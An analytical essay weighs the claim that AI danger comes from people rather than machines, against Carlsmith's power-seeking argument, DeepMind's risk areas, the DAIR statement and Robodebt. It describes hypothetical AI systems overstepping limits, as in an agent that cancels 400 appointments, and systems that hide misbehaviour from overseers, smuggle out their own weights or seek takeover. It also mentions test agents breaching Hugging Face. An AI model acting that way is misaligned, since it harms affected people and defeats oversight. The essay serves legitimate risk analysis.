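# "The danger is people, not machines" as an account of catastrophic risk from AI

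## The claim, the account it opposes, and three ways to read it

Some researchers and company heads warn that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many critics reply that the danger is people, not machines. They argue that if AI brings catastrophe, the companies, states and operators who build, direct or neglect it will have caused it, and that talk of dangerous machines excuses them. The two sides often misunderstand each other because the reply can mean several things, some of which are consistent with the warning.

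The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the warning at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it. The critics include the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, and Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta. They have mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that developed their case rigorously, and had to write out the premises themselves.

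The critics' view, here called the people account, is that catastrophic harm from AI would come from the people and institutions that build, direct or neglect it. They oppose the misalignment account, the view that a capable AI system could itself cause catastrophe by pursuing aims that its makers and users did not intend.

### The misalignment account, step by step

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the argument as six claims about the years to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it.

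1. Developers become able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power (scientific research, hacking, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and whose models of the world are good enough to show what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Developers find it much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that sometimes would, and that still look attractive to deploy.
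4. Some systems, once in use, do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. People fail to correct the problem in time, and it grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave the first claim a probability of about 65% and all six together about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the second figure to more than 10%. He calls these numbers subjective and highly unstable, and they are best read as a report of how worried he was.

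He distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has failed at its task, but there is nothing wrong with its objective. A misaligned system competently pursues the wrong objective, more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation. Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten anyone's survival. His example is a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power only to town A during certain storms, when its designers meant it to supply town B as well. Town B suffers, but the system does nothing to stop engineers from disconnecting it.

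To get from there to catastrophe, Carlsmith relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things help with almost any aim. An agent will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its objectives and acquires more money, computing power and influence, so a planner with a good enough model of the world will tend to pick plans that secure these things. He points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide and seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to take control of ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. The example is a modest one, because the agents acted in a toy world whose designers were not trying to prevent such behaviour. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false, for instance if ordinary training teaches systems to pass over plans that involve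 grabbing power.

Early systems will probably misbehave in ways that people catch, which Carlsmith calls warning shots, but he doubts that these will be enough to get the problem fixed or the systems switched off. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it only to avoid the lies that get caught. More capable systems can better predict what their overseers will notice, so visible misbehaviour may become rarer even if the problem remains. Some developers will also press on despite the warnings, for profit or because a rival will. He compares this to climate change, a problem that is still growing even though the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s.

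Much of the misalignment account is about people. To explain why anyone would release a dangerous system, Carlsmith imagines scientists who engineer chimpanzees cleverer than humans, confine them, and reward them with food for designing vaccines and military strategies. Politicians, generals and firms would all want the chimps' help, and those who refused it would lose to those who accepted it. People would release the chimps out of greed, rivalry and impatience. The misalignment account adds that the chimps would then have objectives of their own to pursue.

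### The people account and its three forms

The strongest form of the people account is the denial claim, that AI systems cannot, or will not in any foreseeable future, be an independent source of catastrophe. Mitchell came near it in a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, where she called the idea of AI escaping control and destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Anyone who holds the denial claim has to reject at least one step in Carlsmith's argument. For example, the philosopher David Thorstad notes in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that one can doubt that anyone will be able to build such powerful systems by 2070, or argue on financial or political grounds that the incentives to build them will be weak.

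The psychologist Steven Pinker's response to the idea of an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one". He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the machine would be dangerous, though his response sounds like a denial. He trusts people not to build it, while Carlsmith is pessimistic about whether they will refrain.

The ranking claim is milder. It is that misalignment is possible, but misuse and concentrated power should come first because they are more likely, nearer or worse. Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm on purpose, and power concentration here means a small group using AI to gain control over others. Hinton is an example of someone who worries about both misalignment and misuse, since he has warned of systems that escape control and of rogue political actors who use AI maliciously.

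The weakest form, the responsibility claim, is that people are answerable for whatever the system did. Critics do not always say which of the three forms they mean. The 2023 statement by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models, can be read in more than one way.

Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent (a system that uses tools to act over many steps with little supervision) to cut its average waiting time. The agent lowers the average by cancelling the appointments of the four hundred patients who have waited longest. One manager insists that software cannot do this by itself and that somebody must have typed the instruction. She is wrong, because the logs show that nobody did. Her colleague thinks the hospital should worry more about criminals who use AI to break into patient records. He may well be right, but that is compatible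 with the agent having cancelled the appointments on its own. The director says, correctly, that the hospital must apologise and rebook everyone. Only the manager's claim conflicts with a misalignment explanation.

Someone who holds the denial claim could accept all of this and fairly answer that four hundred lost appointments are not a catastrophe. The argument should then be about whether such behaviour can grow beyond people's power to correct it. The ranking claim does conflict with the belief, held by many who accept the misalignment account, that misalignment is the greatest danger. But it is compatible with the account itself, since a person can consistently put 10% on catastrophe from misalignment and 20% on catastrophe from misuse.

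### Thin and full agency

Some of the denial claim's appeal comes from the word "agent", which has two senses. In the thin sense, an agent selects actions toward a goal. In the full sense, an agent also understands what it is doing, intends it, and can be blamed for it. A dog that takes a sausage off the counter is an agent in at least the thin sense. People hold its owner responsible without concluding that the dog didn't take the sausage.

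Carlsmith's argument needs only the thin sense. On his definition, a system plans, whether or not it is conscious, if it uses a model of the world to choose actions whose outcomes score well by some criterion, or does something close enough to this that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. AlphaGo, the Go program, qualifies, and he thinks various self-driving cars do too. Thermostats and forest fires do not, because nothing in them models the outcomes they bring about. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he counts a system as seeking takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover.

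So the objection that computers have no desires or malice does not answer the argument. A better objection is that trained systems may lack even thin agency steady enough to support predictions about power. Carlsmith lists this among the most likely ways for his argument to mislead, because one can define planning loosely enough to include many systems and then reason as if they all planned in the strict sense. In 2021 he left open whether GPT-3, a leading language model of the day, did any planning at all. The opposite error is to show that a system selected a harmful action and then blame the system, which thin agency does not justify. Both errors are tempting with an event like the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing.

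### Four areas of risk

Preventing these harms requires a finer division than people against machines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the routes to severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI) into four areas by what drives each one, because that determines which precautions make sense.

| Area | What happens | Key driver | Example |
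|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | The system gives answers that survive human checking, though it "knows" they are wrong |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | The real world is complex | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance, and causes an outage |
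| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Incentives, culture and the like | AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities bit by bit, until humanity has lost control |

The areas overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues address only these two areas. They think ordinary safety engineering can largely deal with mistakes, and that structural risks often call for new norms and institutions, which a developer is poorly placed to create.

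Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" more broadly than the word suggests. They call a harm misaligned if its source lies in the system or its training, so that one could in principle predict it from there, even when the system cannot put the reason into words. A loan-scoring model that has learned a bias against minority applicants is therefore misaligned. A chatbot that jokes about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral has instead made a mistake. They name an adversarial AI as the driver of misalignment, but the loan model is not an adversary, so that driver fits only the worst part of the category.

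Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse has a gap that matters more to the people account. They define misuse as use that goes against the developer's intent, so a company that set out to seize power with its own system would not meet the definition, and none of the other three areas clearly covers this. Yet it is the central case for critics who think the companies are the danger. Shah and colleagues do note that automation may concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the systems, but their measures against misuse consist mostly of the developer blocking outsiders' access, monitoring users and guarding the weights. The wider sense of misuse, any harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about, covers the developer too.

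### Cause, blame and prevention

"The danger is people" can answer three different questions: what caused the harm, who is to blame for it, and where someone could best have prevented it. Suppose a tired carpenter feeds a board through a table saw with his bare hand and loses a finger. His hand and the blade both helped cause the injury. The carpenter may be to blame, or a foreman who removed the guard to save time, or nobody. The best way to prevent the next accident may be to change the saw, since some models now have a brake that stops the blade within milliseconds of touching skin, whether or not the carpenter is tired.

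These questions are easy to confuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), sorts risks by who or what bears "primary responsibility", meaning causal responsibility, to find where to intervene. The main cause is a reasonable first guess, but it may not be the best place to intervene.

Critics of extinction warnings make a similar but bolder argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty. They claim that AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings such as ignorance, recklessness and malice, so reducing those failings would reduce the risk. Since there are good reasons to reduce them anyway, they conclude that there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover.

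Swoboda and colleagues reply with a case in which researchers who work separately, none of them carelessly, produce results that are dangerous in combination. If a defender answers that failing to coordinate is itself a human failing, then every accident with any technology comes down to human failings, and the premise no longer gives any guidance. A defender who instead names the particular failings that matter for AI may have to study takeover scenarios to find them, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues do grant the critics that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people curbed their familiar weaknesses.

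A two-question test helps to keep the people account from going empty in this way. Would more careful people, with the same system, have avoided the harm? Would the same people, with a different system, have avoided it? For the saw the answer is yes both times. A carpenter who used a push stick would have kept his finger, and so would the same tired carpenter at a saw with a brake. Suppose instead that the blade shatters because of a flaw in the steel that no inspection would have found. Now care makes no difference and a different blade does. (Where the harm is deliberate, "more careful" has to stretch to "better intentioned".)

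Without limits, the answer to both questions is always yes, because any saw injury could have been prevented by people careful enough never to make saws, or by a perfect saw. "More careful" should therefore mean the care one can expect of a person in that job, given what could be known at the time, and "a different system" should mean one that somebody could have built or bought then. In the hospital case, the answer to both questions is still yes, because a manager could have required approval for mass cancellations and a better agent would have taken the instruction in its ordinary sense. The people account is hardest to defend when a system behaves well in every test a careful developer thinks to run and seeks power only once it is in use. Carlsmith expects this to be the main way dangerous systems are deployed.

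## The 2023 statement by the authors of the Stochastic Parrots paper

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) the institute wrote that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity, and that extensive research had shown this. A note lists the research in alphabetical order. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI are both there, but the first entry is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. (Mitchell appears there as "Shmitchell", and is not the Melanie Mitchell quoted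 earlier.)

The four had argued that a language model strings words together in likely orders without understanding them, as a parrot might. They also described risks to society, so the citation is partly defensible. But it used their work to support a warning about humanlike machine intelligence, which they thought did not exist.

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru founded, published their answer to the letter on 31 March. By then more than 2,000 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and by 5 May it had 27,565 signatures.

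### The statement, claim by claim

The four authors begin by calling the harms of AI "real and present", and they say that these harms come from what people and companies do when they put automated systems to use. The harms they have in mind are that companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, that synthetic media reproduce oppression and pollute the supply of information, and that power becomes concentrated in a few hands. If the claim covers only these harms, it is compatible with the misalignment account. It would contradict that account only if it covered every harm that AI could ever do, and the words "real and present" suggest that the authors did not mean it so broadly.

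Next they object to the institute's phrase "powerful digital minds". Language of this kind exaggerates what the systems can do and makes people believe that a sentient being is behind the text, so that they trust ChatGPT too readily. It also "misattributes agency". If agency here means full agency, the authors have a good point, but Carlsmith's argument needs only the thin kind. If they mean that the systems lack even that, they are making the denial claim and owe an argument for it. Since they have just been discussing sentience, the full sense fits better. (The dispute over human-like language returned in 2026 with the Hugging Face breach.)

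The statement next says that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", which is the sentence critics of extinction warnings have most reason to quote. That sentence makes only the responsibility claim. The statement concludes from it that companies should have to disclose their training data and model design, make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and answer for what their products produce.

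The charge of distraction runs through the whole text. The authors call it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and they blame longtermism, which they describe as an ideology that ignores the actual harms of today's systems. (Longtermists hold that what happens to people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.)

Apart from two sentences about who signed the letter and why that dismayed the authors, the whole statement sorts as follows.

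| What the sentence claims | Form |
|---|---|
| Present harms follow from the acts of people and corporations | Responsibility, with a claim about causes |
| Regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and labour practices | Ranking |
| Talk of "imagined" digital minds overshadows the letter's good proposals | Denial and ranking |
| Longtermists attend to hypothetical risks and ignore actual harms | Ranking |
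| The letter addresses none of three ongoing harms | Ranking |
| A "fantasized" utopia or apocalypse is a dangerous distraction | Denial and ranking |
| Human-like language deceives people and misattributes agency (two sentences) | Responsibility if agency means the full kind, denial if it means the thin kind |
| Builders are accountable, and the law should make them disclose and answer for outputs (four sentences) | Responsibility |
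| Neither tech leaders nor academics should decide, and the people most affected should have a say (two sentences) | None of the three: a claim about who decides |
| People should not have to adapt to machines, and machines should work for people (two sentences) | None of the three |
| The race to build larger systems is a set of decisions driven by profit, which regulation must shape (two sentences) | Responsibility |
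| The focus should not be "imaginary" digital minds | Denial and ranking |
| The focus should be companies that exploit people and centralise power | Ranking |

The denial claim in the statement rests on three adjectives, "imagined", "fantasized" and "imaginary". Without them, those sentences would still make the ranking claim that people should worry about something else first. The practical proposals do not depend on the adjectives either, so a legislator who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% could vote for all of them.

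### Letter and statement side by side

| Matter | The pause letter | The statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Systems that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" | Companies that exploit people and gather power |
| Who should decide | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not them, and not academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money |
| Synthetic media | Fear of propaganda, and marks that tell real from synthetic | The same marks, which the authors had proposed in 2021 |
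| Work | Machines may take all the jobs | Companies already exploit workers, and some who filter model outputs have PTSD |
| Who answers | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders answer for what their products put out |
| Remedy | A pause, new regulators, oversight of large computing resources, public money for safety research | Enforced transparency and regulation that protects people's rights |
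| The future | Society needs time to adapt | Society should not have to adapt to what a few people decide to build |

The four authors quote with approval the sentence "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." In the institute's letter, it follows four questions about whether to let machines flood the media with propaganda, to automate every job, to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and to risk losing control of civilisation.

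The institute and the four authors disagree about who should decide instead. The institute wanted the laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The four authors did not trust most of those experts, who were enjoying an "AI summer" that Silicon Valley largely paid for. They wanted a say for migrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. This disagreement about power would remain even if both sides agreed on the probability of extinction.

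The authors go too far when they write that the institute addressed none of the ongoing harms. The first question in its letter is about propaganda, and the authors praise its proposal for watermarks. They are right that it did not mention exploited workers or stolen data. They could have made more of the institute's concession, published the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. Every harm on the authors' list comes from such systems, so a six-month pause would have left all of them as they were.

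The statement's sharpest criticism is in a footnote about eugenics. The institute had cited eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had halted. The authors reply that eugenics is a real practice that has harmed people from the nineteenth century to today. Someone who treats it as only a possible catastrophe may well overlook other harms that people have already suffered.

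Both sides see human decisions behind the danger. The institute complains that laboratories are "locked in an out-of-control race", and the authors answer that the race is not inevitable, because companies choose it for profit. Carlsmith would agree, since he thinks competition and profit would lead people to release dangerous systems. The economist Daron Acemoglu signed the letter, although he is better known for worrying about what companies will do with AI than for fearing that machines will revolt.

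### Robodebt: large harm from a machine without agency

An Australian welfare scheme shows how much damage an automated system can do without agency even in the thin sense. From July 2015 to November 2019 the government used a program, soon known as Robodebt, to find welfare recipients it thought it had overpaid. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the program took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review, and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the program inferred an overpayment, and the government demanded the money back.

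Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then stops work and receives a benefit of A$400 a fortnight for the other 13. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 that she earns in the same fortnight. She truthfully reports no earnings while on the benefit and correctly receives the full A$400. But the program divides her A$13,000 income for the year by 26 and treats her as having earned A$500 every fortnight. On that income she would have been entitled to only 400 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200. The program therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$2,600, when she actually owes nothing.

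Averaging gives the right answer when earnings are steady, but many benefit claimants' earnings are not. Peter Whiteford, who examined the method as an expert for the later Royal Commission, explained in the Conversation article *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it was especially unsuited to students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Anyone who did not send more information could receive a demand based on the average alone.

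By Christmas 2016 the government was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, the journal of a lawyers' society. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, the Federal Court found, and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, or roughly A$2,000 each. During the lawsuit it admitted that it had no proper legal basis for claiming debts calculated from averages. It promised refunds and settled for a further A$112 million. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. That brought total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

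The Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". TRT World reports that the inquiry linked at least three known suicides to the scheme. Holmes made 57 recommendations, including a national body to audit automated government decisions. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes her as saying that the automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

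Officials had plenty of warning. The summary in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years. The federal judge wrote in 2021 that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. He found little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to assume "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" rather than a conspiracy. In March 2026, however, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC 2026).

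Robodebt is an excellent example of the present harms that the four authors describe. The program had no model of the world, no aims and no way to predict how its letters would affect anyone. People chose the formula, ignored the complaints and sent in the debt collectors, and it would be absurd to hold the program accountable. Robodebt therefore shows that automation can do serious harm without intelligent machines.

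The machine still made a difference. On the two-question test, more careful officials with the same program would have used its results only as a reason to ask for payslips. The same officials with a program that worked from actual fortnightly pay would not have invented the debts either. Holmes's remark about the missing human element means that a clerk with a bad formula makes a few mistakes a day, and a clerk who checks them may notice the pattern.

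Robodebt shows that large harm can happen without machine agency, but it does not show that a more capable system would bring no new danger. Such harm is consistent with the misalignment account, in which agency would open another route to harm. Robodebt is a good reason to guard against harm caused without agency, but it is not evidence about the danger agency would add. It also lacked the feature that worries Carlsmith most. When ministers finally gave up averaging in November 2019, the program did nothing to keep itself going, because it could not represent their decision, let alone resist it.

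Robodebt also gives some support to extinction warnings, which critics reject partly because they are confident that people would notice a harmful system and correct it. Robodebt's error could be explained in a few lines of arithmetic, newspapers reported the damage, and the system could not hide anything or argue back, yet correction still took three years. Officials could have corrected it sooner but lacked the will, and they might have moved faster if the system had threatened them. Still, the delay makes it hard to be sure that people would act promptly against a system that was good at concealing its errors.

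### Does talk of extinction distract?

Others had made the charge of distraction before the four authors, and many repeated it. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In the title of a *Scientific American* essay that year, Bender and Alex Hanna called for a focus on real harm "over the end-of-humanity hype".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The paper reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants were assigned to read about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits, or to read nothing. Those who read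 saw five headlines with short introductory texts. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them uniform. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how serious they would be.

The people who read the extinction headlines mostly did not rate immediate harms lower than the group that read nothing, which is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction makes people worry less about other harms.

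| Effect of extinction headlines | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | not measured this way | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured this way | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
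| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The "correction" accounts for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments, some of which would look true by chance. The only result that supports the charge is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just missed the usual threshold after correction (an adjusted *p* of 0.051). The third experiment, with more people, did not reproduce it. The headlines did make AI seem more capable of existential harm, so at least some participants must have read them. In the third experiment, participants generally thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

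The experiments are good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry about AI. They are weaker evidence about the statement, whose authors complained that extinction talk "steers the discourse" among newspapers, regulators and signatories, not that it changes the private concerns of someone who has just read five headlines. People filling in a rating scale can also raise one score without lowering another, whereas a parliamentary committee with ten meetings left before the summer has to choose. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many contributors fear AI catastrophe, goes further and cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim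 "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, is more accurate in treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The evidence that talk of extinction has distracted institutions consists mostly of examples. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan observes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its most forceful duties on the developers of very large models, that Britain gave its Frontier AI Taskforce a mandate centred on extreme, hypothetical risks, and that even the EU's AI Act has a section on the systemic risks of general models. Meanwhile, warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm tracks must rely on older and weaker laws. But by his own account the executive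 order also covers civil rights, labour and discrimination, and the AI Act regulates present harms. To show distraction, he would need reason to think that if nobody had mentioned extinction, governments would have done more for the warehouse workers, rather than nothing about AI.

Swoboda and colleagues find the same gap when they write the argument out. Its first premise is that extinction talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and turns legislators toward future systems. The second premise is that these effects draw attention away from today's harms. Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment in generative AI rose sharply, growing nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment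 and the fear, and they add that more investment could pay for work on present and future harms alike. On the influence of executives, they point out that many academics and civil society figures also signed the best-known warning about extinction. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so a critic will want to check the reasoning carefully. Their argument that the causal link is unproven seems sound in form to me, though the link may still be real.

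### Premises, burdens of proof and later positions

A defender of extinction warnings can object that the four authors reject a conclusion without examining the argument for it. They use the word "imaginary" but do not say which of Carlsmith's six claims is false, though doubting each one would require different evidence.

The authors would probably answer that the institute had not offered an argument either. Its letter opened with the claim about human-competitive intelligence and left the support to a footnote, which cited one of their own works. They could add that *Stochastic Parrots* does examine a premise, since a system that only imitates the form of language is unlikely to be able to make plans, and that debating each step of a speculative argument gives it attention they think it should not have. This is a fair answer to the letter, but it would not be a fair answer to Carlsmith,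 who spells out his steps and puts a probability on each.

Gebru made the point about the burden of proof herself in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, an interview with the journalist Gil Duran (2026). She said that when she told reporters "magical machine gods don't exist", they asked how she knew, and that she was not the person they should be asking. Against somebody who announces that a machine god is coming, she is right. Against somebody who puts the risk at 5 or 10%, the burden is less one-sided, because nobody has to prove that a house will burn down before insuring it. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editors and other critics, takes its title from the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. The principle needs limits, since without some evidence of likelihood anyone could claim unlimited resources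 by imagining something bad enough. So the dispute depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and the word "gods" doesn't help anyone estimate that.

By November 2026, when the interview appeared, Gebru's position was if anything harder than in 2023. She now adds an account of motive to the denial claim. She hears a hidden message in the warnings, that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She recalls asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change was the real existential risk, and he replied that it would not kill every human but AI could. She thinks OpenAI and Anthropic turned up the rhetoric because they were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts, and that they now use it as an excuse *not* to sell shares. That last step weakens her case. If the warnings serve the companies' interests whether or not they sell shares,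 we cannot learn much from the companies' behaviour about why they give the warnings. In any case, a speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim, which could turn out to be true or false.

Mohamed El Louadi's preprint *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) makes a version of the denial claim that does examine the premises. He breaks the case for extinction into a chain of three steps: a runaway process of machines improving machines (the "intelligence explosion"), the superintelligence that results, and a lethal conflict between its aims and ours. He looks for evidence of each and reports that nobody has observed any of them.

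He has two lines of evidence on the first link. First, performance has risen smoothly with computing power, and people decided at every stage how much computing power to buy. Second, spending on research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns, but MMLU is a poor measure of that, because a model that already scores 90% can gain at most ten more points.

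A larger difficulty is that Carlsmith does not mention an intelligence explosion in any of his six claims. Systems that people improve slowly and expensively could still become capable enough to worry about, so an argument against the first link does not refute his case. On the third link, El Louadi points out that current models flatter their users, which looks more like excessive deference than cold ambition. This is reasonable, but the flattery is also unintended if the developer wanted accurate answers.

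El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should lower anyone's estimate of near-term catastrophe. It should, but the size of the drop depends on how likely warning signs were to appear by now if the danger were real. Someone might put 10% on catastrophic misalignment and think that, if the danger is real, there was a one in five chance of clear signs by 2025. If there were none, her estimate should fall to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9), or about 8%. To bring it close to zero, El Louadi would have to show that a real danger would almost certainly have produced signs by now, and people who expect the danger only from much more capable systems have no reason to accept that.

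His record also stops eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He could reply that those agents were not superintelligent and that he had already listed "alignment difficulties" among the observable and ordinary risks. But he considers those difficulties highly tractable and says standard techniques have cut the rate of catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude year after year, and the breach is a fair test of those claims.

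## Acemoglu, Narayanan and Kapoor on why misuse should rank first

El Louadi tries to refute the case for extinction risk outright. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that a superintelligence is coming. But they give reasons to worry first about people with powerful tools, and some of those reasons would still hold even if a superintelligence did arrive.

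### Acemoglu on the year before AGI

The year after he signed the pause letter, Acemoglu (2024) complained in *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong* that the debate was mostly about a future superintelligence, when "what ultimately matters is who controls it". Project Syndicate published the article on 5 August 2024.

He asks readers to imagine a date T, say 2040, when someone builds AGI, by which he means a superintelligence that beats people at most mental tasks. He stipulates that no AI system acts on its own until T, and that if one did so earlier, the earlier date would count as T. In the year before T, the systems are already very capable, and people he calls Corporation X control them. X could destroy democracy and enslave everyone if it wanted to, because the safeguards in a model do not bind the company that owns it. So the catastrophe that others expect from AGI could come from people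 before AGI exists.

X might also do the damage without meaning to. If extreme inequality undermines democracy, a company that only wants to enrich its shareholders may undermine it too. Acemoglu doesn't think a rival Corporation Y would help, because competition could make both companies more ruthless. He concludes that even a perfectly aligned AGI would not make us safe, and that we need stronger institutions to restrain technology companies and the governments that control AI.

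Acemoglu dismisses misalignment scenarios as "sci-fi", thinks it highly unlikely that we are on the path to AGI, and says it is false that AI systems have personalities of their own. These remarks lean towards the denial claim, but in his argument about Corporation X he makes only the ranking claim, because he grants AGI and asks what would go wrong first. That argument is better than the one in an earlier article, where he listed the present harms of AI and concluded that people should stop worrying about evil superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* compared that to saying that climate change is causing hurricanes now, so nobody needs to worry about famine later.

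The later argument shows that alignment is not enough for safety, which few people on the other side would deny, but it doesn't show that alignment is unnecessary. If voters bring Corporation X under democratic control, they reach date T with a well-governed company and a system that may still not do what the company wants.

Another problem is that T stands for two dates that could be many years apart. It is when superintelligence arrives, which is why the systems of the year before are so powerful, and it is also when AI starts to act on its own, which is why people are sure to be in control the year before. Agents already work for long periods with little supervision, and in July 2026 some of them broke into Hugging Face. If T is the date when systems start to act on their own, it may have passed already, and the systems of the year before were far too weak to enslave a country. If T is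 the date of superintelligence, systems may have been acting on their own for years by then, and it is no longer obvious who is in control.

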